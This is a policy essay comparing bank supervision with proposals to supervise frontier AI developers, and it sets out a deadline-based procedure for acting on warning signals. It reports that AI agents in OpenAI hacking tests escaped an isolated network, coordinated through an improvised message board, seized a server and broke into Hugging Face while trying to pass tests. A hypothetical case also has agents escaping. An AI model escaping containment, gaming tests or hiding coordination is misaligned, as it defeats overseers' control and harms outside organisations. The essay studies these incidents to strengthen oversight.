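Officials who question a developer's staff may learn of a problem early, but they also need to know how to respond. In most of the bank and AI cases, little was done even though someone knew of the problem long before it caused harm.

### The cases compared

| Signal | Who saw it | How early | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank: weak risk management | Examiners | Four years before the bank failed | Written criticism, then a lower rating seven months before the failure |
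| Signature Bank: slow to fix faults | Examiners | More than a year before the bank failed | A lower rating the day before the failure |
| Wells Fargo: 700 complaints about sales incentives | Examiners | Six years before the fines | Examiners accepted an executive's explanation |
| OpenAI: doubts about the chief executive's honesty | Executives and directors | About a year before his dismissal | The board dismissed him, then agreed within five days to take him back |
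| OpenAI: too little computing power for Superalignment | Staff, then the public | 26 months before the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI closed the team |
| OpenAI: inadequate monitoring of tests | Two employees, who told executives | Months before the attack | No extra security, according to the employees |
| Anthropic: end of the commitment to pause | The public | Unclear, because nobody has defined the harm | Public criticism |

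The bank examiners had the legal power to act on what they saw, but they hesitated. At OpenAI, the employees who saw problems had no such power, and the executives who could act were often the people those employees were criticizing. Bank supervisors mainly needed deadlines for their own decisions. A supervisor of AI developers would first need access to the companies, and would then need deadlines too.

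The table can't show how reliable these signals are, because it mostly lists organizations that got into trouble. Other banks had weak risk departments and survived, and other developers may have ignored similar warnings without consequences.

### How AI developers differ from banks

About 550 US banks failed between 2000 and 2023, enough for economists to measure how well ratings predict failure. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts only three to six US companies at the frontier of AI. If five developers each had a serious accident once every five years, they would have 24 accidents in total over the same 24 years.

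Having so few companies also makes supervision easier. According to the essay, in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of 20 at six AI developers would need 120 people. False alarms would also take up less of the supervisor's time. Examiners who looked into one mistaken report a month at each of five developers would open 60 short inquiries a year, far fewer than the 349 false alarms in the earlier example of 7,000 banks. Restricting the wrong company would be more serious, though, because that company would lose ground to a few rivals that might be less careful.

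A bank's failure is an agreed event with a date, but AI developers have no equivalent. California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). By that account, OpenAI has failed more than 80 times if every loss of control counts as a failure, but far fewer if only break-ins at other organizations count. A supervisor would have to define failure before collecting the data, or each side would later choose the definition that suited it.

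The lawsuit also shows that officials without an examiner's access can lack information they need. A bank examiner could have read the incident records without first opening an investigation, but California had to use subpoenas. The state alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

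### Did earlier signals foretell the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It ran the tests in a supposedly isolated network with some safeguards switched off. On July 8 agents found a way onto the internet, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the tests. These dates and those of the internal warnings below come from an OpenAI technical report.

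| Date in 2026 | Warning inside OpenAI | Response | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Those in charge of incidents still do not know about the message board in July | More than six weeks |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to the tests | On-call staff advise that the tests need not stop | Two weeks |
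| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared software server | OpenAI takes the server offline, adds protections and resumes the tests on July 7 | Six days |

These warnings were technical, but OpenAI's responses are evidence about its management. One team had seen the message board, but six weeks later the leaders who needed to know about it still did not. Silicon Valley Bank's directors similarly lacked information they needed about the bank's interest-rate risk. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

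The clearest governance signal came earlier. Two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation that The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Marcus' *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the employees said no additional security followed.

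This warning was much more specific than a resignation over safety culture, and it seems to have identified an important weakness. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. An examiner who received the emails could have asked who was watching the tests and required an answer before the next test.

Other public signals were less useful. In May, a coalition of more than 50 organizations sent California's attorney general a letter urging him to reopen his deal with OpenAI, citing evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The letter came two months before the attack, but it was about OpenAI's charitable mission and assets and gave no reason to inspect a test network.

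#### Why one case cannot settle the question

Reporters found the emails after the attack, when they had a reason to look. Nobody knows how often executives at AI developers overrule such warnings without anything going wrong.

Suppose researchers had records of five developers for 20 years, or 100 company-years, of which 20 included a serious accident and 80 were quiet. Executives had overruled a safety warning before 16 of the 20 accidents. If they had also overruled one in 32 of the quiet years, an accident would have followed 16 of the 48 overruled warnings, or a third. Accidents occurred in only a fifth of all years, so the signal would be useful. But if executives had overruled a warning in 64 of the quiet years, an accident would have followed 16 of 80, or a fifth, and the signal would be worthless. The attack on Hugging Face adds one accident to such a record and no quiet years, so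 it can't show how often executives overrule warnings without an accident following.

Managers may also not be the main cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. Toner, a former OpenAI director, writes in the commentary *Helen Toner* (2026) that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers do not know how to prevent one. OpenAI similarly argues that California has singled it out over a problem every major developer has found, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

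If companies with very different managers had equally serious incidents, that would suggest the technology matters more than the managers. But Anthropic and Meta may have ignored warnings too, and outsiders have no comparable record of what their staff reported.

The investigations so far have not settled whether poor governance gave an earlier warning of the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, not which managers knew of the risk. California alleges that the attack was foreseeable, and a trial could make more internal records public, as the Musk trial did. But a court would decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and it could rule against the company on the technical alerts alone, without deciding whether governance problems had given an earlier warning.

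### Proposals for supervising AI developers

Researchers had proposed closer supervision well before the attack. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes how a bank-style supervisor could work. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff. In response, they could give informal guidance, delay a launch, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

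Wills combines access with discretion because the risks of AI are uncertain and rules written now may soon be out of date. Supervisors could build expertise first and restrict developers only if serious risks appeared. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* adds that the same staff should follow one company all year, because some of the worst dangers may arise while the company develops a model rather than when it releases one. The attack supports this point, since the model most responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

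Toner also wants outsiders to look inside the companies. She writes that no existing policy would have required anyone to tell the government about the attack. As a first step, she suggests running safety tests on a company's best internal models every quarter. In the longer term, she thinks AI policy could borrow the practice of placing resident examiners inside large banks.

Many proposals for AI regulation apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead, for example if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The paper points out that OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the usual computing threshold. This is an argument against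 the computing threshold that Wills gives as an example, but not against supervision.

They think AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals because of how risk arises. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulating the company would also cover faults that no test of a model would find, such as quietly abolishing an internal safeguard. They describe, but do not endorse, the option of requiring a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. Under such a rule, a long vacancy in that post would be a violation and not just a warning sign.

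A developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. The objection that dangerous abilities could spread to small developers is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-level regulation might then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary for the leading companies.

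Other proposals would rely less on a supervisor's judgment or on government:

- ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for "rules-based and enforceable" federal standards. It says all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments.
- Ball has separately proposed private standards bodies that the government would license but not run, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*.
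- *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with contracts while governments write laws. Investors, insurers and cloud providers would make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer.

*Who Can Say No?* also objects that the comparison with bank supervision fails across national borders, because a developer facing a restriction could move its work abroad. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) addresses risks that build up at several developers at once, which a supervisor who rates each company separately could miss. The similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest this gap is real.

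A law could combine rules with discretion by letting supervisors decide what a signal means but setting firm deadlines for deciding. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had wide discretion and used it to delay action.

### A procedure with deadlines

The following procedure assumes a public supervisor with a bank examiner's access. The deadlines are only examples.

1. *Receive and verify the signal.* Staff, former staff and outsiders can all report a concern. Within two weeks, examiners check it against the company's records or find a second witness. If they can do neither, they file it and go no further.
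2. *Judge whether it bears on safety.* Examiners identify the danger and the safeguard that the problem might weaken. A dispute over advertising would normally stop here.
3. *Rate management against written factors.* Within another week, examiners score the company from 1 to 5 and record each fault under one factor only, to avoid double counting.
4. *Require an answer.* A named executive has 30 days to correct the facts or fix the problem.
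5. *Inspect.* If the answer is late or inadequate, examiners visit the company, test its controls and finish within 30 days.
6. *Restrict only when other evidence agrees.* A restriction requires both a management rating of 4 or 5 and separate evidence of danger, such as a model that escaped from a test.

The first five steps take at most 81 days, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors worked on a memorandum for more than seven months without finishing it.

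The last step requires more evidence because mistakenly restricting a developer does more damage than mistakenly questioning one. Suppose a poor management rating wrongly flags three in ten safe developers, and the technical evidence wrongly flags one in ten. If the errors are unrelated, requiring both would wrongly restrict only three in 100. But the supervisor would also miss more dangerous developers. If each kind of evidence catches eight in ten of them, requiring both would catch only 64 in 100.

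This resembles the "material financial risk" test in the CAMELS proposal, which could make early warnings rarer. But here, evidence about management would be enough on its own for examiners to give a poor rating, demand an answer and inspect. The supervisor would also need an emergency power to stop a dangerous activity for up to two weeks while it gathers evidence.

A developer could appeal a rating or restriction to a panel that had no part in the examination, and the panel would have 30 days to decide. Inspections would continue during the appeal, and a restriction would stay in force unless the panel suspended it. Without these rules, a developer could use appeals to delay every remedy until after a launch.

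The supervisor would write the conditions for ending a restriction into the restriction itself. The Wells Fargo cap listed the steps but never defined a satisfactory result. Another danger is restarting work without understanding what went wrong. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 after repairing the weakness it knew about, but those in charge still did not understand how the agents were working together, and agents reached the internet again the next day. A sound exit condition would have required OpenAI to explain the cause before restarting.

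After the attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks to correct its mistakes, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. OpenAI chose to pause and also decided when it had done enough.

### The procedure at an invented developer

Northmoor, an invented AI developer, has had no head of safety testing for four months. It promised in its safety framework to publish a report on how it protects its most dangerous tests, and that report is six weeks late. A supervisor who knew only these two facts would ask when Northmoor planned to fill the post and publish the report.

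Then an engineer tells the supervisor that Northmoor is testing agents' hacking skills with its monitoring system switched off. By day 10, examiners have found from the logs that 9 of the last 40 tests ran without monitoring. All three signals now concern the same danger, because the missing head of safety testing would have had to approve each test and the late report would have described its safeguards.

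On day 21 the examiners give Northmoor a 3 for management and demand an answer. On day 51 Northmoor appoints an acting head with the power to stop tests, and publishes the late report. It refuses to restore full monitoring until after its next launch, because monitoring slows the tests. Examiners inspect and find from the firewall's records that agents reached the internet during two of the unmonitored tests.

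| Factor | Finding on day 21 | Score | Finding on day 81 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of safety staff | Post vacant, and the deputy can't stop a test | 4 | Acting head can stop a test | 2 |
| Response to warnings | Managers never answered the engineer | 3 | Executives put the launch ahead of a known fault | 5 |
| Control of dangerous tests | No monitoring in 9 of 40 tests | 3 | Agents escaped twice | 4 |
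| Published commitments | Report six weeks late | 3 | Report published | 2 |
| Management rating | Set by judgment | 3 | Set by judgment | 4 |

The four factor scores average 3.25 on both days, although Northmoor has become more worrying. Its executives now know about a serious fault and have chosen to leave it unfixed. The examiners lower the rating to 4 because they judge this outweighs the improvements.

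The supervisor now has a poor rating and separate evidence of danger, so on day 85 it bans hacking tests that lack full monitoring. Northmoor can continue all its other work. The ban will end when the company has explained both escapes, completed 40 monitored tests in a row and shown that outside experts can't break out of the test network. Northmoor appeals, and the panel upholds the ban on day 115. The company meets the conditions about six weeks later.

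If the logs had shown that the monitoring was always on, the engineer's report would have gone no further after day 10. The false alarm would have taken up a few days of Northmoor's staff time.

The case is harder if the firewall kept no records, because Northmoor's failure to monitor its tests would then have left the supervisor without the evidence it needed to restrict the company. To avoid rewarding that failure, the supervisor should treat missing records as evidence of danger when the company had a duty to keep them.

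### Objections to acting on governance signals

#### Companies may buy silence

If supervisors counted complaints or resignations, developers would have a reason to prevent them. They could offer generous pay to people who stay quiet, keep a powerless safety chief in post to avoid a vacancy, or stop putting concerns in writing. Whistleblower laws can ban some contracts but not generous pay.

Examiners can partly get around this by choosing whom to interview, including people who are about to leave, and by reading test records that exist whether or not anyone complains. They should also treat hiding a fault as worse than having one. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous property in a model triggered regulation, developers would have a strong incentive not to look. Developers would similarly have an incentive to hide faults if reporting one always led to a worse rating than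 concealing it.

Dismissals can also discourage staff from speaking. Two of the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked on its investigation of the attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

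Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but an examiner could inspect the records behind each dismissal. The three wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak". Staff would be safer talking to an examiner with a legal right to interview them than to an evaluator whose access depends on the company.

Unlike examiners, some evaluators need a developer's invitation, which puts them under pressure too. METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. It stood by its conclusions.

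#### Staff may resign for effect

An employee might exaggerate in a resignation letter to win an argument, attract attention or help a rival. The procedure limits the damage from exaggeration because examiners respond to a resignation only by asking a question, and go further only if they can verify a specific claim. How many people read the warning should make no difference. For example, Jacob Coxon's widely read warning on leaving Anthropic gave examiners less to check than the two OpenAI employees' private emails about monitoring.

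A public inquiry could harm a company even if the claim proved false, so the supervisor should keep the early steps confidential. But confidentiality also hides a supervisor's failure to act, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank.

#### Supervisors may be arbitrary or captured

Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. One harsh examiner matters more among five developers than among thousands of banks, because a single mistaken restriction could change which company leads the field. Two examiners could score each company separately before comparing notes, and the supervisor could give written reasons for every rating. Examiners would still disagree sometimes, which is another reason to require separate evidence before restricting a company.

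Capture means that a regulator starts to serve the industry instead of the public. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, this can happen because regulators hope for a well-paid job at a company they supervise, or because they come to share the views of the people they see every day. The essay argues that capture is a worse problem in supervision than in other kinds of regulation, because supervisors have so much discretion. AI developers can pay far more than any government, so the danger is probably greater there than at banks.

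Long waiting periods before examiners can join a developer would help, but would also make it harder to recruit experts. Moving examiners between companies would weaken personal ties but waste some of their knowledge. Deadlines also help, because a supervisor who wants to do nothing must record that decision and give a reason. The supervisor could publish how many signals it received, how many it verified and how often it missed a deadline, without naming the companies.

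A captured supervisor could still meet every deadline by giving weak excuses. An outside auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office, should read a sample of closed cases each year, including those in which the supervisor decided that a warning was unrelated to safety.
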